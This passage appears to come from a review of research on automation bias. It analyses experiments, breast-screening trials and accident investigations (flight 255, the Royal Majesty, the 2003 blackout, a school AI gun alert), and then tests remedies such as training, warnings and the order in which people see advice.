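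Kahn and colleagues report that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. These percentages include the trials in which the AI was right. The rates are much higher when calculated only from trials in which the error was possible.

| Trials in the denominator | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong AI advice (prediction from the paper's statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
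| Trials with wrong AI advice after a correct first answer (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row assumes that half of the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. The true figures could differ somewhat, but the choice of denominator clearly matters as much as the difference between the two groups.

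The practice scores also suggest that skill could explain that difference. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they could do the task, rather than because military or AI training had made them more careful with automation. With two possible answers, 52% is about what people would score by guessing, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their first answer to the AI's, even if their first answer happens to be right. The difference remains after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

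The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that distrust of algorithms was far more common than automation bias. It states that the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but its trial counts (516 and 1,592) are close to the totals expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (524 and 1,560). The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which people kept an answer the AI agreed with, and it should not count as evidence of distrust.

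Participants in both groups switched about as often after a human analyst's advice as after an AI's. The cadets paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a more surprising result from mammography, where a second reader often reviews the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI as if it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it flagged more healthy women. In these two settings, people were no more prone to accept a computer's mistakes than a person's. The term "automation bias" may partly describe how people respond to advice from any source they consider competent.

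### Difficulty, the order of judgement and frequent mistakes

The choice of denominator explains much, but not all, of the gap between rates of 4% and 80%. People also follow wrong output more often when they find the case hard. Error rates with wrong advice were high among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists and among Lyell's students, who missed half of the unsafe medicines when unaided, but not among advanced residents reading plainly worded reports.

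It probably also matters whether people make their own judgement before they see the advice. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the suggestion available when they rated each image, whereas Cabitza's clinicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. People who have already reached their own answer may give the aid too little weight, as participants in the dot experiments did. But these studies differ in many other ways, so only experiments that vary the order can measure its effect.

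The aids in these experiments made mistakes unusually often. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, and in Lyell's, the system was wrong for half of the patients who had alerts. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, gave 94 radiographers and students advice from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but did poorly on images from a hospital. Participants' trust fell during the study, even though each saw only three examinations.

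As in the laboratory experiments on missed events, mistakes this frequent may have made people warier than they would be with a highly accurate aid. But a highly accurate aid also has fewer chances to cause errors. If Lyell's system had been right for 95% of patients, and students had made both errors every time it was wrong, they would have averaged 0.23 errors per patient, compared with 0.56 without alerts.

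## Systems in use and accident investigations

Breast screening is a good test of whether the errors seen in these experiments also occur in practice, because screening programmes count the cancers they find and can later count the ones they missed. Accident investigations describe in detail what people could have checked when an aid failed, but they can't provide such counts.

### Detection software in breast screening

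Two large American studies found little benefit from the older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 facilities, seven of which began using the software. Radiologists in those seven then recalled more healthy women and ordered about 20% more biopsies, but the rate at which they found cancer hardly changed (4.15 per 1,000 screenings before and 4.20 after). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared readings by 271 radiologists, who caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the share of cancers caught was clearly lower with the software. This may be because they had come to depend on its marks, or because the women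 they screened with and without it differed.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a current AI system and avoided that problem by randomly assigning women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

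*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines figures from three summaries of the trial, by HealthDay, epocrates and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

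| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With about 53,000 women in each group, the interval cancer rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. A difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial aimed only to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse, which it did, and AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The recall rate was slightly higher with AI in an interim analysis that Sánchez describes (2.2% against 2.0%), but the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

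Per 1,000 women, screening found 1.4 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found then, and others might never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis). The expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were advanced or aggressive.

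The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was much larger but not randomised. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and the study compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI with 201,079 for whom neither did. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked an area for the radiologist to look at again.

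In a breast screening study, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests. Radiologists working without AI found 5.7 and recalled 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so the number of cancers each group missed is unknown.

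Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tag in their work list when they chose. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" with AI and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations according to the tag and the pair of radiologists. Several checks supported the correction, but it is less convincing than random assignment.

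### Cancers that the software considered normal

These totals don't show how readers handle a cancer that the software has given a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the software version used in the MASAI trial, when tested on Norwegian mammograms, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 0.65 of the 5 cancers that two radiologists find per 1,000 women would have scored 9 or less. In the AI group, only one radiologist would have read those examinations, after seeing a fairly reassuring score. If that radiologist overlooked half of them, the loss would be about 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women, which the overall gain of 1.4 would hide.

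In PRAIM, missed cancers in examinations labelled normal could have had only a small effect on the total detected. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read those examinations in the AI group and every cancer among them had gone undetected. The group's advantage in cancer detection fell from 17.6% to 16.7%.

The study also reports outcomes separately for the examinations that the software tagged as normal, which allows a comparison between radiologists who used the software and those who did not. The rates below are calculated from the published counts, without the study's statistical correction.

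| Examinations tagged as normal | At least one radiologist used AI | Neither radiologist used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

Radiologists with AI found about 45% fewer cancers per examination in this group. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Detection of unmarked cancers fell by the same proportion in the Nottingham experiment (from 71% to 39%), but this group had too few cancers to make much of the match.

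The recall rate was slightly higher with AI, whereas it should have been lower if the "normal" tag had simply made radiologists less willing to recall women. They may have recalled the wrong women, or the two groups of examinations may have contained different numbers of cancers to begin with. Radiologists could switch to the old software for a difficult image, even one the AI had tagged as normal. Those in the control group may also have seen the tags, so they weren't a completely unaided baseline. The figures for both groups leave out cancers that nobody found.

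Even if the AI caused the whole difference, the loss was small compared with the gain. At the control group's rate, radiologists with AI would have found 36 cancers among the normal examinations, 16 more than they did. But they diagnosed 204 cancers after an alert made them reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

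The study also shows that radiologists get little feedback about this kind of error. In 20 months, 119 radiologists found only 45 cancers among the examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Most would have seen at most one, which is too few to learn how far to trust the tag.

### The take-off warning on flight 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable parts of the wing provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft hit a light pole just beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. A warning should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but the warning system had no electrical power. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the power loss to a circuit breaker but could not determine why the breaker had stopped supplying current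 (*Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC*, 1988).

The pilots had other ways to discover the problem. The first item on the taxi checklist required both of them to confirm the position of the flaps and slats aloud, but they never ran that checklist. The cockpit indicators also showed that the flaps were up, though they were outside or at the edge of the area that pilots normally watch during take-off. At the start of the take-off, the automatic throttle did not engage because the crew had skipped another item on the same checklist. They fixed this within seconds but apparently did not consider whether they had skipped anything else.

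The warning system had worked after the aircraft landed at its previous stop about two hours earlier, so it lost power sometime after that. Its failure light came on only for faults inside the unit, not for a loss of external power. The first officer spent at most two seconds checking the circuit breakers, and the breaker may have failed after that check. A working system would have had about 44 seconds to alert the crew between the increase in engine power and the first stall warning.

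The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, and listed the unpowered warning as a contributing factor. Investigators considered whether the pilots relied on the warning to catch such a mistake, because some Northwest crews tested their settings by briefly advancing a throttle while taxiing and assumed the aircraft was ready if nothing sounded. But the NTSB found no indication that reliance on the warning explained this crew's omission. A runway change, a missed turn and a new weather broadcast had interrupted their usual routine, and the crew probably thought they had already completed the checklist.

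Nine years after that report, the NTSB wrote in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the crew had apparently relied on the warning instead of checking the flaps and slats. It cited its 1988 report, which had found no sign of this, and misidentified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 as a Boeing 737. The 1988 account is more reliable because it came from the investigation itself. In that account, the warning failed to alert the pilots to their mistake but did not cause it, so the crash is not a clear example of an omission error.

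However, the lack of a flap warning may have misled the pilots a few seconds later, when the stall warnings began at lift-off. The NTSB thought it would have strengthened their belief that the wings were set correctly. They had also heard several reports of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. They probably tried to escape from wind shear, but they needed to lower the nose slightly or extend the flaps, and they had only 14 seconds to work this out.

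### The Royal Majesty's position

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a clearer case, because its navigation system kept reporting a wrong position while correct evidence was available. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. The ship drifted 17 miles off course while the display showed it on its planned route.

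In June 1995, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice for about 33 and a half hours that its GPS had lost the satellite signal. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver had sounded an alarm when it switched to dead reckoning, but the alarm lasted one second and came from the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected the louder external alarm. After the switch, small letters on the receiver's screen showed that it was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant and read positions from the same screen every hour, but they all testified that they had not noticed the letters.

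They then plotted these positions by hand on a chart. The captain required this as a check, but it couldn't detect the error because the positions came from the faulty source. An automatic alarm compared the satellite receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two agreed almost perfectly. Both checks would have worked only with a position source that didn't share the receiver's error.

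The ship had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The ship was probably many miles off course by then, so his account is hard to believe, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. A shallow-water alarm might have alerted them up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it on the harbour setting, which effectively turned it off.

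The evidence outside the ship was more ambiguous at first. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane, and a target appeared on the radar at about the right time, distance and direction. The target was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck, and glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it clearly. His mistake was to accept the radar target without confirming what it was.

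His replacement, the second officer, had much stronger reasons for doubt. Shortly after 20:30, lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lane cannot normally see. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but at about 21:45 he told the captain that he had. The satellite position showed the ship on course, and he thought the radar might have failed to show the buoy. Soon after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did not act on them. This is close to what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, in which a person knows of contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. However, he did not look up the lights on the chart, so he may not have understood that they contradicted the display.

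The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated system, the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course, the cruise line's inadequate training, and defects in the system's design and procedures. It noted that satellite navigation had worked well on the ship for three and a half years, so the officers may have thought a second source was unnecessary.

### The alarms before the 2003 blackout

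On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). Nearly two hours earlier, at 14:14, the alarm system had failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. According to the Los Angeles Times' account of the official findings, *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, and took no action that might have contained the problem.

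The operators still had access to much of the raw data. According to BTW Media, the system that collected grid measurements kept sending valid information, but the operators did not switch to effective manual monitoring because they didn't know the alarms had failed. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reported that the regional grid coordinator and FirstEnergy also spoke at least three times while the problems were growing.

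FirstEnergy's operators did not begin to suspect their alarm system for more than 90 minutes, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America. NERC criticised them for not recognising the failure even though no new alarms had arrived since 14:14. It also pointed out that they could have warned neighbouring grids to watch FirstEnergy's system more closely if they had discovered the failure earlier.

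According to BTW Media, the joint US-Canadian investigation identified four groups of causes. Besides the alarm failure, these included FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, inadequate tree-cutting and weak support from the regional coordinators. So working alarms might have let the operators contain the outage, but the lines would still have touched the trees.

In both this case and flight 255, a failed aid was silent, just as a working aid is when it has nothing to report. Reliability figures for a working aid don't account for such failures. The aid in the earlier example announces 99% of events, and an event occurs in one of every 1,000 cases. When the aid works, an event has occurred despite its silence about once in 99,000 silences. If the aid is out of action 1% of the time and nobody can tell, the risk roughly doubles, to about one in 50,000. During a breakdown, the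 risk is one in 1,000, about 100 times what the user has learned to expect.

### A cancelled alert at a school

A false alarm at a US school shows that checking an alert does not help if the result does not reach the person who acts on it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system called Omnilert flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was holding a bag of crisps after football practice. According to the Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education later found that the system had reacted to his hand movement, not the bag.

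The county's safety staff checked the alert and cancelled it. The principal nevertheless reported it to the school's resource officer, who called the county police, according to AFRO, a Baltimore newspaper. According to district records cited in Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, the system gave the alert at 19:04, staff had cancelled it by 19:06, the principal reported it at 19:17 and police arrived at about 19:23. They pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him before finding that he had no weapon.

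The safety staff therefore caught the aid's mistake within two minutes. If the principal knew about the cancellation and reported the gun anyway, that would be a commission error. If not, the main fault was in communication, and a warning about automation bias would have made little difference. The police had less information, since they were responding to a report of an armed person. They could have asked whether anyone had reviewed the image, but had little time to find out. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of officers questioning the alert at the scene.

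The school system and the company said the software had worked as designed. The inspector general recommended more training, and the school system promised annual retraining and clearer instructions for alerts outside school hours. Clearer instructions seem more relevant than training, because the people who checked the image had already judged it correctly.

### What accident records leave out

None of these cases shows how often an aid causes errors. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many times the aid failed without an accident and how often people without the aid made the same mistake. Investigators rarely have either figure. Ships ran aground before satellite navigation existed, and one grounding can't show whether the technology made groundings more or less common.

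Accident reports also leave out most of the errors that an aid prevents. If crews tried to take off with the flaps retracted 1,000 times and the warning sounded 999 times, 999 crews would stop, correct the setting and depart a few minutes late. Only the remaining flight would be likely to crash, so someone who read only accident reports would conclude that the warning had failed every time it was needed. Northwest pilots described take-offs that they had to abandon because the warning detected a slightly incorrect trim setting. PRAIM, by contrast, recorded both the cancers found after an alert and those found despite a reassuring tag, so the two can be compared.

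People who know how a case ended also tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. An investigator can list the *Royal Majesty*'s missed clues together, but the officers encountered them over a day and a half, among many observations that seemed normal. The NTSB made some allowance for this. Almost two hours before the grounding, fishing boats had tried to radio a cruise ship that was in the wrong place. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because the position they gave was 17 miles from where he believed the ship was and the call did not sound urgent.

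Investigators' explanations also do not always provide independent support for the laboratory findings. The NTSB cited the 1993 three-task experiment and work by Mosier and Skitka to explain why the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had trusted their display. The facts of the case fit that research well, but the investigators already had the theory in mind when they interpreted them. The two accounts of flight 255 are a reason for caution, because the crew's behaviour became an example of reliance on automation only after that idea was well known.

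## Experiments on ways to reduce the errors

A remedy that makes people reject more wrong advice can increase their errors if it also makes them reject more correct advice. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 of them are correct. If training leads people to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, it prevents 20 errors. But if they also reject 5 more of every 100 correct ones, and each of those rejections leads to a mistake, the training adds 45 errors. If r is the share of recommendations that are correct, a remedy reduces total errors only when it lowers the rate at which people follow wrong advice by more than r ÷ (1 − r) times as many percentage points as it lowers the rate for correct advice. In this example, r ÷ (1 − r) is nine.

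A good remedy makes people better at telling the aid's right output from wrong, which signal detection theory calls an improvement in sensitivity. A remedy that only makes people warier changes their threshold. An experiment that measures errors only when the aid is wrong can't distinguish between these two effects.

### A second person, training and a prompt

Skitka's follow-up to the student flight task tested a second crew member, training and an on-screen prompt in one experiment. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

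For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. Each crew also had one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Crews could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Crews must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| Crews must verify, and learned about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Neither the prompt nor a second person significantly changed the number of commission errors. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and nothing in the experiment significantly changed them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article on crews and training.

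Skitka concludes that teaching people about the two errors works better than ordering them to verify. The difference between the first and last rows is convincing, but the difference between the last two is less convincing. Judging by the published standard deviations, and assuming 32 crews in each group, a difference of 0.72 would arise by chance about one time in seven. Skitka also doesn't report how these crews handled the events that the aid got right. The lesson may have helped students recognise wrong instructions, or just made them less willing to follow any instruction.

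The students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions, while those with the ordinary training followed 64%. The lesson was therefore worthwhile if it did not make them reject many correct instructions. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is true of these students if "prevent" means "eliminate".

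It is more surprising that a second crew member didn't help. If two students each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, the pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected such a difference. The co-pilots presumably relied on the aid for much the same reasons as the pilots, and they also had arithmetic to do. The pilot and co-pilot may also have relied on each other to watch the gauges. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A partner with no other work and no access to the aid's messages might have been more useful, but the crew experiment didn't test this.

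### Why training reduced only one kind of error

An instruction appears at a definite moment, and a student who remembers the lesson needs only to glance at one gauge or the map to check it. When the aid misses an event, the student has no cue to look. Because the needles returned to normal after ten seconds, students had to keep looking away from the tracking task throughout the flight to catch missed events, and they usually found nothing wrong. It is much easier to add a check to something one is already doing than to keep up a search that rarely finds anything. The "Verify" prompt appeared only with an instruction, so it couldn't remind students to look when the aid missed an event.

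Another reason is that people learn about an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. Bahner and colleagues warned all the students in their experiment with the simulated space capsule that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected the faults.

| | Warned only | Warned and met two misses in training |
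|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to respond to the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to respond to the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Students whose training included misses by the aid made far fewer omission errors at the first unannounced fault than the other students did. The difference had almost disappeared by the second fault, presumably because the other students had by then seen the aid miss one too. The main advantage of the training was therefore that students learned the aid could miss faults before a miss mattered. Each group had only about eleven students, but such a large difference at the first fault is unlikely to be due to chance.

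The training did not change how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses or how many followed a wrong one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them check more while the aid was silent. They recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs.

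Experiencing the aid's failures in training probably improves discrimination, because students respond by looking at more evidence. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, an early wrong diagnosis likewise made later commission errors much rarer, without measurably slowing students down. But Bahner and colleagues report no results for the students' other tasks, so the extra checking may have worsened their performance on those.

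Early failures do not always make people more careful. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the other half, but this had no effect on how they handled the next seven. This may be because some workers did not notice the early errors, whereas Bahner's students had feedback on their performance. If so, a failure in training helps only when the trainee finds out about it.

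### Accountability and pay

Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their decisions, which might have encouraged them to check more, had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may reduce errors even if imposed accountability does not, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Because of this ambiguity, and because the researchers found the pattern only after the main analysis, it is weak support for any remedy.

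Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. This may be because the bonus was small and most people could not win it. The workers' mistakes also suggest that many of them did not know enough to do better, even if they tried harder. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

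### Judging before seeing the advice

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make fewer errors when they form their own view before seeing the aid's output, so that they have something to compare it with. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

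In one condition, 86 participants saw the AI's answer along with the faces. In another, the same participants answered first. They saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer. The table gives the share of pairs they got wrong, calculated from the published breakdown. The first answers in the second condition serve as an unaided baseline.

| | First answer, without advice | AI's answer shown with the faces | Own answer first, AI shown only if it disagreed |
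|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the AI got right | 10.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Pairs the AI got wrong | 25.6% | 28% | 38% |
| All pairs | 11.7% | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Answering first made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall difference between the two ways of showing advice was small enough to be due to chance.

The design explains why errors increased on the pairs that the AI got wrong. When a participant made the same mistake as the AI, no disagreement appeared, so the participant had no reason to look again. When the participant was right, the AI's wrong answer appeared and sometimes changed their mind. Errors on these pairs could therefore only increase after the first answer. A system that shows only disagreements will never correct mistakes that people share with the aid, however carefully they consider the disagreements.

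In this experiment, participants who answered before seeing any advice ended up agreeing with the AI more often across all the pairs, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They agreed less often with the advice they saw, but they saw it only when their first answer disagreed with it. Kokje and colleagues' breakdown of the results therefore doesn't support their conclusion that delaying advice can reduce reliance on wrong advice but leads people to reject more correct advice.

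In another of their experiments, 80 participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and they asked for it on 27% of pairs. Compared with always showing the advice, giving them the choice made them less accurate when the AI was right and possibly a little more accurate when it was wrong. They seemed to rely on the AI less in general, and overall accuracy hardly changed. When participants asked for the advice, they were more likely to follow it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

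The experiment gives little reason to expect that a change in timing alone would reduce errors, though judging first could still help in other tasks. An aid that always shows its answer after the person has judged would at least reveal when the two agree, and a radiologist who searches the whole image before seeing the software's marks may find something the software missed.

### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

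*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings with an invented medical task. Participants classified tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each of the 60 samples and got ten wrong, always those with the same 60 to 40 split of colours. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

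| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First, 175 participants | No accuracy information | 29% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| Second, 198 participants | No warning | 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| Third, 243 participants | No warning | 35% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
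| | Same warning, but no AI | 4% |

In the first two experiments, the warnings reduced errors on the samples that the AI got wrong and barely changed errors on the others, as a remedy should if it helps people tell when the AI is right from when it is wrong. But in the third experiment, the same warning as in the second had no significant effect while the AI was on. Even the warned participants made about eight times as many errors on the samples that the AI got wrong as people without the AI.

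Vicente and Matute emphasise the advantage of stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between those two groups in the first experiment could easily have been chance. They also conclude that the warning in the third experiment protected people once the AI was off. Error rates on the same kind of sample were then 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% for people who had never used the AI. This is weak evidence of protection, because the warned group did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

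The task also made warnings unusually likely to help, because people could judge the samples well without help and could correct a label they doubted by looking at the cells. A warning is less likely to help someone looking at a faint shadow on a scan, because doubting the AI does not make the shadow any clearer. They may instead reject more of the AI's advice, including correct advice.

The warnings may have served more as reminders than as new information. In the first experiment, participants who were given no information about the AI's accuracy followed many of its mistakes, even though they estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, slightly more than the true 17%.

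### Confidence scores and explanations

A number for how likely an aid is to be right could help people decide which of its outputs to check. Kokje and colleagues tested this by adding a score to the AI's answer for how similar it rated the two faces. Participants were no more accurate overall when they could choose to see the score than when it always appeared. When they had the choice, they asked for it on only 13% of pairs. On those pairs, they still accepted most of the AI's correct answers, but somewhat less often than on pairs where they did not ask. In a comparison between experiments, participants did better with just the AI's answer than with the answer and a score. Similarly, Bartlett and McCarley found that numbers for the strength of the evidence made no detectable difference in the dot task.

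Explaining the AI's output has also had mixed results. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved performance, others in which they had no effect and some in which they made people follow more wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and AI. One difficulty is that a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation, and the presence of any explanation may increase trust.

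A different approach is to give people evidence for and against a decision. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), only 62.6% of participants looked at both sides in every round, and the thinking they described did not differ markedly from that of people with other kinds of AI support. Manzey's students completed fewer of the checks that required more work, so a display seems more likely to help if it makes the relevant raw data quicker to examine than if it adds more to read.

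### Marking the image and keeping a record

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested the effects of displaying a box around suspicious areas on chest X-rays and of keeping the AI's results on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers wrote the "AI" results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. They left one radiologist out of the analysis because that radiologist suspected the study's real purpose.

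| Error | No AI | AI results kept, no box | AI results deleted, no box | AI results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up for a cancer that the AI labelled normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Follow-up for a healthy patient that the AI labelled abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

When radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, they ordered more unnecessary follow-ups after false alarms than when they believed the hospital would delete the results. They also missed more cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to leave a record of having disagreed with the AI, since agreeing may seem safer if the case reaches court. The fear of lawsuits could be much stronger in a real hospital than in an experiment. But deleting the results would also remove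 evidence that investigators need to find out how often the AI was wrong and how the radiologist responded.

The box is more likely to have improved discrimination. With it, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had labelled normal and caught more of those that the AI had labelled correctly. The first result is puzzling because the AI drew no box on X-rays it labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, which left them more attention for these.

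Practice is an equally plausible explanation, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times. Each condition also had only 20 readings (five radiologists and four missed cancers), so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. Even with boxes, the error rates on these cases were much higher than without AI.

### The effort of disagreeing

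The way people record a disagreement can also affect how often they disagree. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a worker who accepted the AI's figure only had to click "Correct". Half of the workers could reject a figure just as easily, while the other half had to find and enter the right value.

The extra work of having to enter a value led workers to accept more of the AI's mistakes but also to wrongly change fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The requirement appears to have made workers less willing to reject figures, but no better at recognising mistakes.

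Whether such a change helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Workers with less favourable views of AI rejected more figures, which probably helps explain why they were more accurate. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, discouraging corrections could increase overall accuracy while leaving more of the AI's mistakes in the data. An organisation that relies on reviewers to find those mistakes should therefore make rejecting an output about as easy as accepting it, and ask for the correct value in a separate step.

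### Remedies for rare unannounced events

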